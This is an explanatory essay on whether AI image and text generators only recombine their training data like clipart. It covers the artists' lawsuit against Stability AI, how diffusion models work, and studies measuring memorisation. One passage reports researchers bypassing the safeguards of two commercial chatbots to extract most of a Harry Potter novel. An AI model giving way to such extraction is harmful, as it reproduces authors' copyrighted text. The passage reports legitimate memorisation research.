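# Whether AI systems that recombine their training examples create new work, and the comparison with clipart

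## The argument that generators only recombine, and how the systems work

Image and text generators are AI models trained on very large numbers of existing examples to produce pictures or prose. They became widely used by the public in 2022, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Artists, lawyers, programmers and philosophers disagree about whether any of those images is a new work.

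A user might type "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream" into an image generator and get a picture within seconds. As far as anyone knows, nobody had drawn that scene before. When the user posts the picture, a critic might reply that the program pasted it together from other people's pictures of dogs, hats and ice cream, much as a person makes a flyer from clipart.

The dog is the worked example in a complaint that three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed in January 2023. They sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt. The complaint gives the critic's argument in full, and it appears in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023) as an exhibit from a separate case against Stability AI. Judge William Orrick dismissed many of the claims that year and the artists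 filed an amended version in November, as Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases in United States District Court* (2023) reported. The original is therefore out of date as a legal document, but it is still a good source for the reasoning.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Put in order, the argument goes:

1. The model keeps copies of its training works (the copying premise).
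2. The model assembles every output from parts of those works (the assembly premise).
3. Assembling existing parts does not make a new work (the novelty premise).

Therefore generators create no new work.

The artists' lawyers wrote that Stable Diffusion contains a compressed copy of every image it was trained on, and they compared the model to a folder holding billions of JPEG files. They argued that such a system can only blend those stored images, since no other visual information enters it, and that the results "add nothing new". But they conceded in the complaint that an output is unlikely to closely match any specific training image. Matthew Butterick, one of the lawyers, made the same concession on the website that announced the suit, where he held that the outputs derive from the training images whether or not they look like them. Showing that an output differs from its nearest training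 image therefore does not answer their argument.

The conclusion follows from the assembly and novelty premises alone. The copying premise adds support by explaining where the parts come from. One premise can be true while another is false. A model might hold near-copies of a few thousand famous pictures but draw most of its outputs from general patterns, in which case some copying is real and the assembly premise is false. Or it might keep no whole pictures and build everything from small fragments. The novelty premise isn't specific to machines and applies equally to a quilt. Refuting one premise also doesn't show that outputs are new, because a generator that returned a whole training picture would assemble nothing but still create nothing new.

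### Who rejects which premise

People who reject the conclusion that generators only recombine tend not to answer each other's points, because they object to different steps in the argument. James Vincent, writing in The Verge shortly after the artists sued, denied both that the models copy images and that they assemble pictures from those copies. He wrote that they store mathematical representations of patterns, not images, and make each picture from scratch. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel disputes that reply in *Elements of Style* (2024). He argues that a laptop doesn't store images in Vincent's sense either, since a photo file is also a set of numbers from which a computer can draw a picture. Sobel also rejects the defence that outputs are merely similar to the training images, because someone who makes a collage out of photocopies and then washes it blue has still made a collage.

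Sobel concludes that the question "is it a collage machine?" has no factual answer, and that the useful question is what exactly the generator reproduces from the works it trained on. The first claim goes too far, because although the label may be a matter of choice, some of what people mean by it is measurable. Researchers can prompt a model many thousands of times and count the near-copies. They can also remove a picture from the training set, retrain the model, and check whether its output changes.

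In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher at Georgia Tech and IBM Research, accepts that AI assembles building blocks from what it has been shown, but says people do the same with what they have seen, heard and dreamed. Anyone who agrees, and still thinks people make new things, has to reject the premise that recombination can't produce anything new.

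The assembly premise also leaves the size of the parts unspecified. The blog essay *What does it mean that AI is "remixing existing work"?* describes an algorithm that cuts small rectangles out of many dog photos and stitches them into a "frankendog". Anyone would call that remixing, and the essay considers it obvious that Stable Diffusion does not work this way. With text, a program that joined a sentence from Dickens to a sentence from Shakespeare would be regurgitating, but one that took a single word from each would be doing what every writer does. The essay concludes that "AI is just remixing" is unverifiable because nobody says how small the pieces are. That is true of the slogan, but the premise becomes testable once the size and kind of part are specified. Readers who commented on the essay were divided. One, who had made a few thousand AI images, denied that the models reproduce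 chunks of existing pictures, except for a few that appear everywhere, such as the Coca-Cola logo and the Mona Lisa. Another, citing folk songs that share whole verses, held that almost all human creativity is remixing.

### Training and weights

A generator is a large network of numbers, called weights, which are random at first and produce meaningless output. To train it, a program has the network make a prediction about an example from the training set, measures the error, and shifts every weight by a tiny amount in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next example. Stable Diffusion's examples were captioned pictures from the web, catalogued by a German nonprofit called LAION. The blogger Andy Baio looked through 12 million of the 2.3 billion pictures and found stock photos, Flickr and Pinterest uploads, and images from shops selling art prints.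 Sobel reports that the artist who appeared most often was Thomas Kinkade, with 9,268 images.

Each training example, such as a photo of a dog or a bus, slightly changes the same set of weights, and the next few billion examples change them again. When training ends, the weights are all that the model keeps of its training set, so it generates pictures without access to the originals. The copying premise depends on whether someone can still recover a particular picture from the weights, which researchers call memorisation.

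Training a diffusion model produces one set of weights, shaped by all the training images. The artists' lawyers wrote that the model finds and stores the sequence of steps that rebuilds each image, but training stores no such sequences.

### Removing noise

Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and many other image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. In training, the program adds random noise to a picture, sometimes a faint speckle and sometimes so much that hardly anything of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy version and predicts the added noise. The program then compares the prediction with the actual noise and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

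To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise with no picture underneath. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a little of it and feeds the result back into the network. After a few dozen rounds, a picture has formed. A different random start gives a different picture, which is why one prompt yields many results. At each noise level, the network in effect supplies a rule, called the score function, for which way to change every pixel.

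Under this training method, a network that performed as well as possible on a finite set of pictures would always reproduce one of them exactly. Giulio Biroli, a physicist at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, told Quanta Magazine that diffusion models which worked perfectly "should just memorize", but that in practice they produce new samples. So the artists' lawyers had a point about the target of training when they wrote that the primary goal of a diffusion model is to reconstruct its training images. The pictures people argue about exist because trained models fall short of that target.

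### Prompts and latent space

An image generator must turn a prompt into numbers before the prompt can guide the picture. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion do this with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. In training, it receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and must pick out the true pairs from the N × N possible ones. After training, it produces similar lists for a photo of a dog in a cap and the words "a dog in a cap".

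The noise-removing network is trained on captioned pictures, so its predictions come to depend on the captions. It corrects the same grey blur differently when the caption mentions a dog than when it mentions a bus. During generation, the network receives the numbers for the prompt in every round. Many systems also run each round twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

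The lawyers compared a prompt to a search query that selects stored images whose captions contain "dog", "baseball cap" and "ice cream", but the system does no such lookup. They also predicted that it would have difficulty generating the dog, because few if any training images combine all three things. In their own test from that period, every dog seemed to have a cap but only one seemed to be eating ice cream, which partly supported their prediction.

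Latent space causes the most confusion. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values for each, takes 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's first version worked in a latent space, where the same picture takes 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. A pair of networks called an autoencoder does the conversion. One compresses the picture, the other rebuilds it, and training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The compressed version can't store every pixel independently, so the networks have to learn features that suit pictures in general. Sobel notes that these features need not match anything a person would notice or could describe.

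One can treat each such description as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar pictures lie close together. The points in between are also meaningful. Sobel reproduces an experiment in which programmers moved in small steps from the prompt for a watercolour of a golden retriever at the beach to the prompt for a photo of a bowl of fruit. Every step produced a picture, with progressively less of the dog and more of the fruit.

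A latent image is a compressed description that the autoencoder can compute for any picture, including one taken this morning. The complaint mistakes this method of describing pictures for a collection of compressed copies of the training set, stored in the model to be blended. The finished model contains the two networks that do the converting, but not the descriptions they produced during training. Sobel's caution still holds, because a copy in another format is still a copy. If someone can regenerate a training picture from the weights, the lack of stored descriptions matters little to the person who painted it.

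### Predicting the next piece of text

Text generators work differently. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and repeats. Engineers call this kind of model autoregressive. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token in real texts more probable. The prompt is the beginning of the text that the model continues.

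A language model works with tokens, which can be smaller than words. In an example from the remixing essay, ChatGPT was asked to merge the names of two invented people, Ricky Alyson and Rowland Zeb, and produced "Rilyand" and "Zeblyson". The essay doesn't rate these names highly, but ChatGPT is unlikely to have copied them whole from anywhere.

### The generators of 2026

Autoregression and diffusion no longer correspond to text and pictures respectively. In March 2025 OpenAI built an image generator into its language model GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2025) described it as autoregressive, in contrast to the diffusion model DALL·E. To generate a picture this way, a model must represent it as a sequence of tokens. One method, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image*, cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed list of about 128,000.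 An autoregressive model can then generate the picture patch by patch, as it would generate a sentence. The NVIDIA model instead fills in hidden tokens, in the manner of a diffusion model, and runs about 42 times faster than the autoregressive system NVIDIA compared it with. Other systems combine the two approaches, such as NVIDIA's *Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image* (2026), which pairs an autoregressive network with a diffusion network.

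Companies keep most of how the most popular systems work secret. On 29 November 2026 Arena (2026), which ranks models by users' votes, had OpenAI's models in the first three places for art, with systems from Microsoft, xAI, ByteDance, Reve and Google behind them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released Images 2.0 in the spring, it declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms and doesn't explain how the model makes a picture. Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* describes Images 2.0 as a model that generates image tokens in order and passes them to a small diffusion model, which turns them into a picture. That description is plausible, but it is a guess.

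The artists' lawyers wrote that all AI image products operate in substantially the same way. That was roughly true of the products they sued over, but it is no longer true of all AI image products. Most close studies of image generators have used diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights and training data outsiders could examine. An explanation of how removing noise produces pictures outside the training set may not hold for a model that generates pictures token by token, and Quanta Magazine raises the same doubt about language models.

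## What a clipart library is and what the comparison claims

Clipart consists of ready-made drawings that people buy or download to decorate things such as newsletters, menus and birthday cards. The owner of a clipart library can list everything in it, so a user can know in advance which images it will never supply. This makes the comparison with image generators more precise than most.

### From printers' cuts to Openclipart

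Clipart is named for the practice of clipping pictures out of printed booklets. Before computers, someone laying out an advertisement cut out a drawing, glued it to a board representing the finished page, added the text and sent the board to the printer. The trade called these pictures stock cuts or printer's cuts. Harry Volk Jr., a journalist turned advertising man in Atlantic City, New Jersey, began selling books of them in 1948. In the 1950s a booklet cost $2.50, or subscribers could get a set every month for five dollars. The price included permission to use the drawings for any purpose, so a small newspaper could illustrate its pages without hiring an illustrator. Volk's own illustrators, many of them comic artists, worked anonymously and mostly dealt with him by phone. One of the busiest, Thomas B. Sawyer, was publicly identified only decades later.

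The software company T/Maker released ClickArt for the Apple Macintosh in 1984, with pictures by Mike Mathis, Joan Shogren and Dennis Fregger. The early packages held about 200 images each, and by 1995 the company was publishing a collection of more than 500,000. Microsoft Word 6.0 came with 82 pictures. Microsoft's Office website offered over 140,000 items by 2014, but that December Microsoft closed the library and sent users to Bing's image search. Openclipart, which Jon Phillips and Bryce Harrington started in 2004 as an offshoot of a collection of flags, has more than 180,000 drawings by over 8,000 people, who waive their copyright so that anyone can use the drawings.

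Some clipart files store a picture as a grid of pixels. Others, called vector files, store a geometric description of its lines and curves, which the computer uses to redraw the picture at any size.

### Making a flyer

*Forget AI—We Need More Clip Art*, an article in The Nation, describes how its writer made fruit-stand menus and imitation shop catalogues as a child, using pictures from CD-ROMs. Years later, the writer needed a flyer for school, found that Word had replaced clipart with bland stock photographs, and drew the picture by hand.

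The job would have been quick with a good library. Suppose the flyer needs the dog from the artists' complaint, wearing a baseball cap and eating ice cream. The user searches for "dog", picks one and puts it on the page. They then find a cap, shrink and tilt it, lay it over the dog's head, and put an ice cream cone in front of the mouth. The software offers a few operations: moving, resizing, rotating, flipping, recolouring, and putting one item in front of another.

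The pieces may not fit together. If the dog is in profile and every cap in the library faces the viewer, the cap will look wrong however the user stretches it. The dog won't be licking the ice cream unless someone drew a licking dog. Since different people drew the pictures, the dog may also have a thick cartoon outline while the cone has delicate shading. A larger library makes a good match more likely, but it doesn't change what the user can do with the pictures.

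### Five expectations

If a generator were a clipart library, and the prompt were only a way of choosing from it, the following should hold.

A clipart library stores every item whole, so the owner of a ClickArt disk can open any drawing on it exactly as the artist left it. If an image generator works the same way, someone with the right method should be able to recover any training picture from its weights, including obscure ones.

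(b) People can recognise the items in the output. The dog on the flyer is the same dog as in the catalogue, apart from a change of size or colour. If the comparison holds, it should be possible to match a generated picture piece by piece to the training set.

(c) Each part of the output comes from an item that someone could name, and removing that item changes the picture. Without the cap's file, the user would have to pick another cap, but removing any of the thousands of files the user never opened would not change the flyer. The equivalent test for a generator is to retrain it without a given picture and see what changes.

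(d) Everything in the picture except the arrangement comes from the library. If the library has no dog or no side view of a cap, the picture can't include one.

(e) Someone drew each item and licensed its use. Sawyer drew for Volk, and Volk sold permission to print the drawings.

The copying premise amounts to (a). The assembly premise, with parts the size of a clipart item, amounts to (b), (c) and (d) together. The list does not include the novelty premise, because a person could accept every item and still call the flyer a new work. Copyright law can protect an original arrangement of clipart.

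Unlike the other expectations, the one about licences can't be tested by experiments on a model. Stable Diffusion fails to meet it, which is one of the artists' main grievances. Their lawyers wrote in the complaint, hosted by Justia, that Stability AI had not tried to negotiate a licence for any of its training images. They also cited a statement by Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive at the time, that future versions would use fully licensed images. Sobel relates how the illustrator Iris Luckhaus discovered 3,280 of her pictures in the training data, including early drafts that she hadn't known anyone could find online. Clipart publishers did not always respect permissions either, and some later compilers reprinted Volk's drawings against his terms. But a customer who bought a booklet from Volk had paid for the right to use it, so on licensing the clipart comparison is more favourable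 to the generators than their critics intend.

### Who makes the comparison

The clipart version of the comparison is common in conversation and has no particular author. Even the essay in The Nation claims only that DALL-E and Midjourney serve the purpose clipart once did, filling blank space on a page. This describes how people use the pictures, and would be true however the generators made them.

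The best-documented comparison similar to the clipart one is in the artists' complaint of January 2023, where their lawyers called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". The artists have since amended the complaint more than once, most recently in October 2024 according to the list in The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al. (3:23-cv-00201)*. Sobel traces the idea of a collage machine to social media arguments in 2022, where critics said that AI samples other pictures, whereas people take inspiration from them. By the end of August, the month Stable Diffusion was released, one user had replied that the program was not an automatic collage machine because it stored no image information to copy and paste.

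The lawyers made many of the claims that the clipart comparison implies. They wrote that the defendants' products can output a copy of any training image at any time, which is the strongest version of the idea that the library keeps its items whole. They described each output as derived from the particular images the system draws on, which implies that someone could name those images. They also wrote that a human artist could easily draw the dog in its cap, whereas the system can never exceed the limits of its training images. But they did not claim that people will recognise the parts, since they conceded that outputs rarely look much like any one training image.

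The lawyers' main illustration helps to explain the concession. They reproduced a figure from a 2020 diffusion paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who blended photographs of two faces in two ways. Averaging the photographs pixel by pixel gave two translucent faces, one on top of the other. Adding noise to both photographs, averaging the noisy versions and having the model remove the noise gave a single convincing face. The lawyers argued that the two methods are equivalent because both derive a picture from the same two sources.

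The two methods may be equivalent in law, but only the pixel method, which lays one half-transparent picture over another, resembles something a person could do with clipart. The other method can produce a nose halfway between two noses, which no tool in a clipart program does. Sobel compares the pixel method to gluing half an orange to half a pomelo, and the other method to growing a tangelo, a hybrid fruit. The lawyers' example is a cross between two pictures, so "collage" is an odd name for it. The researchers also supplied the two photographs it blends. A user who types a prompt supplies none, and the figure doesn't show that the model retrieves two photographs to blend.

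### Collage, parrots, JPEGs and papier-mâché

People have tried many other comparisons. *A Catalog of “AI” Art Analogies*, by Aaron Hertzmann, lists eleven, and for most of them it notes what is useful about the analogy, what its users imply and how it misleads. Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher, has compared computer-made art to photography since his 2001 doctoral thesis. He acknowledges that people who make this comparison want to stress that photography also once seemed to automate art and then won acceptance, and that they pass over the harm to working artists and the question of where the training data came from.

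Hertzmann discusses collage together with musical sampling, and observes that people use the analogy to reach opposite conclusions. Hip-hop showed many listeners that musicians could make a new art form out of pieces of old recordings, so a defender of AI art can call it collage as a compliment, while a critic can use the same word to mean direct copying. Writing in 2023, Hertzmann considered the evidence for widespread copying very weak. He added that nobody had yet studied whether the models copy bits and pieces, and that this might be hard to study rigorously because one can't report every match as a copy. This is a problem for the expectation that people can recognise the parts. A patch of plain blue sky in a generated picture will match patches in thousands of training photographs, which doesn't show where it came from. A match on a distinctive dog would be much better evidence.

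People usually compare text generators to parrots, on the view that the generators repeat their training data without understanding it. Hertzmann thinks the analogy helps deflate talk of sentience by making clear that a machine can write acceptable text without understanding. But he objects that parrots repeat isolated words and phrases and cannot compose a coherent essay. The comparison therefore doesn't explain how a chatbot puts phrases together, which is the question at issue.

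In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail, and the artists' lawyers used the same idea when they described diffusion as lossy compression. Hertzmann thinks the phrase conveys an important truth, that the model fits its data approximately and loses some of it, but wrongly suggests memorising or collaging when the model forms new and plausible combinations. If a generator is like a blurry JPEG, we should expect degraded copies of whole training pictures, with every part in its original place, but if it is like a clipart library, we should expect sharp copies of fragments in new places.

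An example from Chiang's article, which Sobel retells, falls between the two. Some modern photocopiers save space by storing a single image for parts of a page that look alike and reusing it for all of them. Usually nobody notices, but copiers have printed the wrong numbers on building plans because one small label looked enough like another. The output looks like a copy of the original page, but the machine has assembled parts of it from a tiny library of images that it made a moment earlier.

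The legal scholar Matthew Sag proposed papier-mâché as a better comparison than collage. An object made from glued scraps of newspaper may show hints of print, but it has no meaningful similarity to any of the articles. Sag therefore thinks a collage could plausibly infringe the copyright in one of its pictures, while a papier-mâché bowl could not. Sobel credits him with asking what information a model copies, when others argue about how it copies. But he thinks the analogy fails because papier-mâché works at least as well with blank paper, while a model trained on blank pages or gibberish would be useless. Print matters to papier-mâché only when it stays legible. Sobel imagines a tree sculpted from news articles about climate change and left unpainted so that visitors can read them, but that sculpture would be similar to its sources.

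Sobel's criticism shows that a generator depends on the content of its training works, which the newspaper analogy hides, but it doesn't show that the outputs resemble any particular work. A model could need millions of expressive pictures to work at all and still produce images in which nobody could find a piece of any of them. Sag's claim about resemblance and Sobel's about dependence can therefore both be true, but only resemblance affects whether a viewer would recognise the parts.

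### Whether the question has a technical answer

Sobel thinks the collage question has no factual answer, partly because the phrase "collage machine" is vague. People who use it to insult Stable Diffusion presumably don't think the human brain is a collage machine, but they haven't explained what separates mechanical reproduction from intellectual reproduction. Sobel asks whether a brain is a collage machine when its owner is making a collage. Opinions about which technologies merely reproduce have also changed. Nineteenth-century courts heard arguments about whether a photograph was direct evidence or hearsay. In 2023, critics accused Samsung of faking pictures of the moon because its phones used heavy computation to improve blurry shots and arguably added detail the sensor had never recorded.

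His point that a photo file is also a set of numbers applies even more clearly to vector clipart. A clipart CD-ROM stores a drawing of a dog as a set of formulas for curves, but it still contains the drawing.

In Sobel's view, "collage machine" is a proxy for the question of whether people should treat the technology as a paintbrush or a photocopier, and the answer has no legal weight because someone can infringe copyright with either tool.

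His argument counts against the loose phrase, but most of it doesn't apply to the clipart expectations. Those expectations don't depend on how a computer encodes a picture, or on whether a process is mechanical or intellectual. Counting near-copies and retraining a model without a particular picture give the same results whether one calls the weights mathematics or storage.

Recognising the parts takes more care, because they may have been altered. Sobel describes how the artist Jeff Koons scanned images from advertisements, superimposed them digitally on landscapes and had assistants paint the result on canvases ten feet by fourteen. The painting contained no scrap of a magazine, but the court that described the process still called the composition a collage. A fair test for recognisable parts therefore has to allow for some changes to them, but if it allows for every possible change, any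 picture will match any other. Clipart software offers only a few ways to change an image, and these provide a reasonable limit. A tester can allow for moving, resizing, rotating, flipping, recolouring and overlaying, and nothing else.

Collage machines also exist, so a generator can be compared with one. *CLIP-CLOP* (2022) presents a program that makes pictures by arranging image patches from a collection. The program adjusts how it places and transforms the patches until CLIP scores the collage as a good match for the user's prompt. The patches are stored whole, so an observer can point to each one in the finished picture, and removing some from the collection would force the program to build the picture differently. Someone could run the same checks on this program and on Stable Diffusion to find out whether the two behave alike, without first defining "collage machine".

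The rest of Sobel's objection is about degree. If a model reproduces one training picture in a million, some people will call it a mostly empty clipart library, and others will call it a different kind of thing that has a fault. Measurement can't settle which description is right, and a court may care more about the single picture than about the proportion.

The size of the parts matters just as much. *CLIP-CLOP* includes a version of *The Fall of the Damned*, Rubens's painting of bodies tumbling into hell, made entirely from patches of animal pictures. Every patch comes from the collection, but together they form a crowd of falling figures that no single patch contains. So the expectation that nothing will appear that isn't in the library holds for the individual patches but not for the whole scene.

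## Copying: how much of its training data a model keeps

If a model kept copies of its whole training set, someone with the right method could extract any picture or text in it from the weights. Researchers have been trying to do this for several years, and have recovered photographs, company logos and a few entire novels, but not most of what they looked for.

### What counts as memorisation

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the computer scientist Cooper and the law professor Grimmelmann define a model as having memorised a specific piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

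Under this definition, a picture that only resembles a training picture is not memorised, because it is not a near-exact copy. A stock phrase from a book doesn't count either, because it is not a substantial portion of the book. A style or subject comes from many works at once, so an output that shares one need not copy any specific piece. The copy must also come from the model, so a chatbot that repeats a sentence the user has just typed has not shown memorisation.

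Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction for images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama. They did not count it as memorised, because even the four closest training photographs differed greatly from it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish what a model has memorised from what it outputs. They call it extraction when a user deliberately gets a copy out of the model, and regurgitation when the model outputs a copy whatever the user intended. A model can memorise a work without ever outputting it, so experiments that count copies in outputs tend to underestimate how much the model has memorised.

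### A few bytes per picture

The most studied version of Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, which take up 3.56 billion bytes at four bytes each, a common format. Nasr and colleagues put its training set at 160 million pictures, which leaves about 22 bytes per picture, roughly the length of the phrase "a dog in a baseball cap". Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, count over 2 billion pictures in the first stage of training, which leaves less than two bytes per picture. By comparison, the compressed latent description of one picture takes 16,384 numbers.

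Twenty-two bytes per image is too little to store recognisable copies of 160 million varied photographs. The artists' complaint is therefore wrong that Stable Diffusion contains a compressed copy of every training image.

The average does not rule out copies of some pictures, because a model need not divide its capacity evenly among its training pictures. If latent descriptions were stored at one byte per number, a thousand would take about 16 million bytes, less than half a percent of the weights. The entire file would have room for about 217,000, or 0.14% of 160 million pictures, with no space left for anything else. Stable Diffusion does not store pictures in that format, so this is only a guide to scale. It suggests the weights have plenty of room for a few thousand memorised pictures, but only experiments can show whether they contain any.

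### Searching Stable Diffusion for copies

Somepalli and colleagues looked for copying similar to the reuse of clipart. They counted an output as replicating training data if an object in its foreground or background also appeared in a training picture, identical except for small changes like those made by flipping, blurring or recolouring.

Comparing whole pictures would have missed a collage. If an output combined a car from one photograph with a tree from another, a similarity score that placed it close to both photographs would also have to place them close to each other, though they have nothing in common. So the researchers also tried cutting each picture's numerical description into chunks and scoring each pair of pictures by its best-matching chunk. They tested ten detectors on ten collections of images, some of which they made themselves by pasting patches or cut-out objects from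 one photograph into another. This made the study better equipped than most to detect a generator that assembles pictures from existing pieces, as a clipart program does.

The researchers first trained their own small diffusion models. A model trained on 300 celebrity faces produced mostly copies. One trained on 3,000 faces still produced blatant copies, but infrequently. One trained on the full set of faces produced pictures no closer to the training pictures than the training pictures were to one another. An existing model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed no significant copying in 100,000 outputs.

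Stable Diffusion copied more, despite its far larger training set. Of the pictures the researchers generated from 9,000 training captions, about 170, or 1.88%, scored above the similarity threshold where they saw significant copying. In one, the object and the background came straight from a training picture and only the painting had changed, which is very much like making a flyer from clipart. A phrase that online shops use to advertise prints produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time.

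The 1.88% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers could search only 12 million training pictures, less than 0.6% of the total, so they must have missed copies. But they did not confirm a copy in every picture above the threshold, and captions from the training set may prompt more copying than ordinary requests do. Even so, none of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption had produced it.

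Nasr and colleagues used a stricter test and looked where copies were most likely. They found the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 outputs from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different random starts should give different pictures, so they suspected a memorised original if ten or more of the 500 came out nearly identical. They compared the outputs tile by tile, because comparing whole pictures had matched unrelated ones with plain grey backgrounds. They found copies of 94 training pictures within a strict limit on pixel differences, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. Most were photographs of a recognisable person, and others showed products or logos.

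The researchers recovered 0.03% of the pictures they tried, and nearly all of those had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures and recovered none. These results do not support the lawyers' claim that the products can output a copy of any training image at any time.

Other models copied more than Stable Diffusion. The same researchers recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights. They also trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and generated about a million outputs. These included copies of 1,280 training pictures, 2.5% of the set. The rate of copying depends on the model and its training set, so the rate for Stable Diffusion can't be applied to image generators in general.

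### Newer image models

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what Webster calls template copies, which reproduce most of a training picture but vary part of it. A detector has to mask out the varying part to recognise the match. Newer systems still produced template copies, including some whose makers had removed duplicates from the training set.

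Exact copies are much rarer in models whose makers removed duplicates from the training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore tests ways of suppressing memorisation on both exact and template copies for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but mainly on template copies for version 2.0. It uses a list of 500 pictures that Webster had found to be memorised, many of which no longer gave a close match in version 2.0. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes copies of a whole picture from copies of a part, and notes that partial copies are harder to detect and prevent.

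This result complicates the clipart comparison, because the copies that persist in newer models are the ones most like clipart, with a fixed piece and something new around it. None of these studies gives a copying rate for the image generators that most people use in 2026, whose makers keep the training sets secret, so outsiders can't search them.

### Whole books from language models

Text is easier to check for copying, because two passages can be compared word for word. But short phrases such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance, so researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it memorisation.

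Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability reached one in a thousand, which takes an average of about 87% per token.

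The researchers also ran the test on books published in 2025, after the models' training ended, to check that it was detecting memorization rather than fluent guessing. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel. The table shows, for two books, the share of the text in passages that a model would complete word for word at least once in a hundred attempts. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

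| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used in training. Defendants in copyright cases quote averages like this to call memorisation a rare bug. The average is about right for Kadrey's work but far too low for J. K. Rowling's. A model this large has room to store some books much more fully than others, since the text of a novel takes about half a million bytes, a negligible part of a model with 70 billion weights.

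Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four of these chatbots in late summer 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not of Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

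Most of the researchers' attempts to extract eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost the whole text of two of these, along with two older books in the public domain. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised, so a random sample would presumably have yielded less. All four models date from 2025, and later models may give different results.

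A much higher estimate appeared in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave three leading models extra training on one writer's books, tested them on other books, and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book this way. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that measurement. The study counted every match of five words or more and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Together the outputs came to roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself, so many ordinary five-word phrases will match by luck. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, which could give away some of its wording, and the study reported no control test to show how many matches arise without any memorisation.

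Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies and so has a rival method to defend, but the objection about five-word matches holds regardless. It doesn't apply to the longest passages in the disputed experiments, which ran to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as real. Cooper also finds it very plausible that extra training could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in commercial models.

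### Why copies arise and what reduces them

A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly would produce only copies of its training examples, so the question is why real models copy only some of them.

Repetition explains much of the copying. Each time a picture comes up in training, it pushes the weights in the same direction. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training pictures that Stable Diffusion's outputs matched very closely appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for the typical picture in the set they searched. Duplicates can't be the whole cause, because the small face models made copies from sets that were unlikely to contain any. Somepalli and colleagues also point out that if every picture appeared 1,000 times, a model trained for the same number of steps would come out the same as if every picture had appeared once. So copying depends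 partly on how much more often some pictures recur than others, and partly on how many times the model trains on each one.

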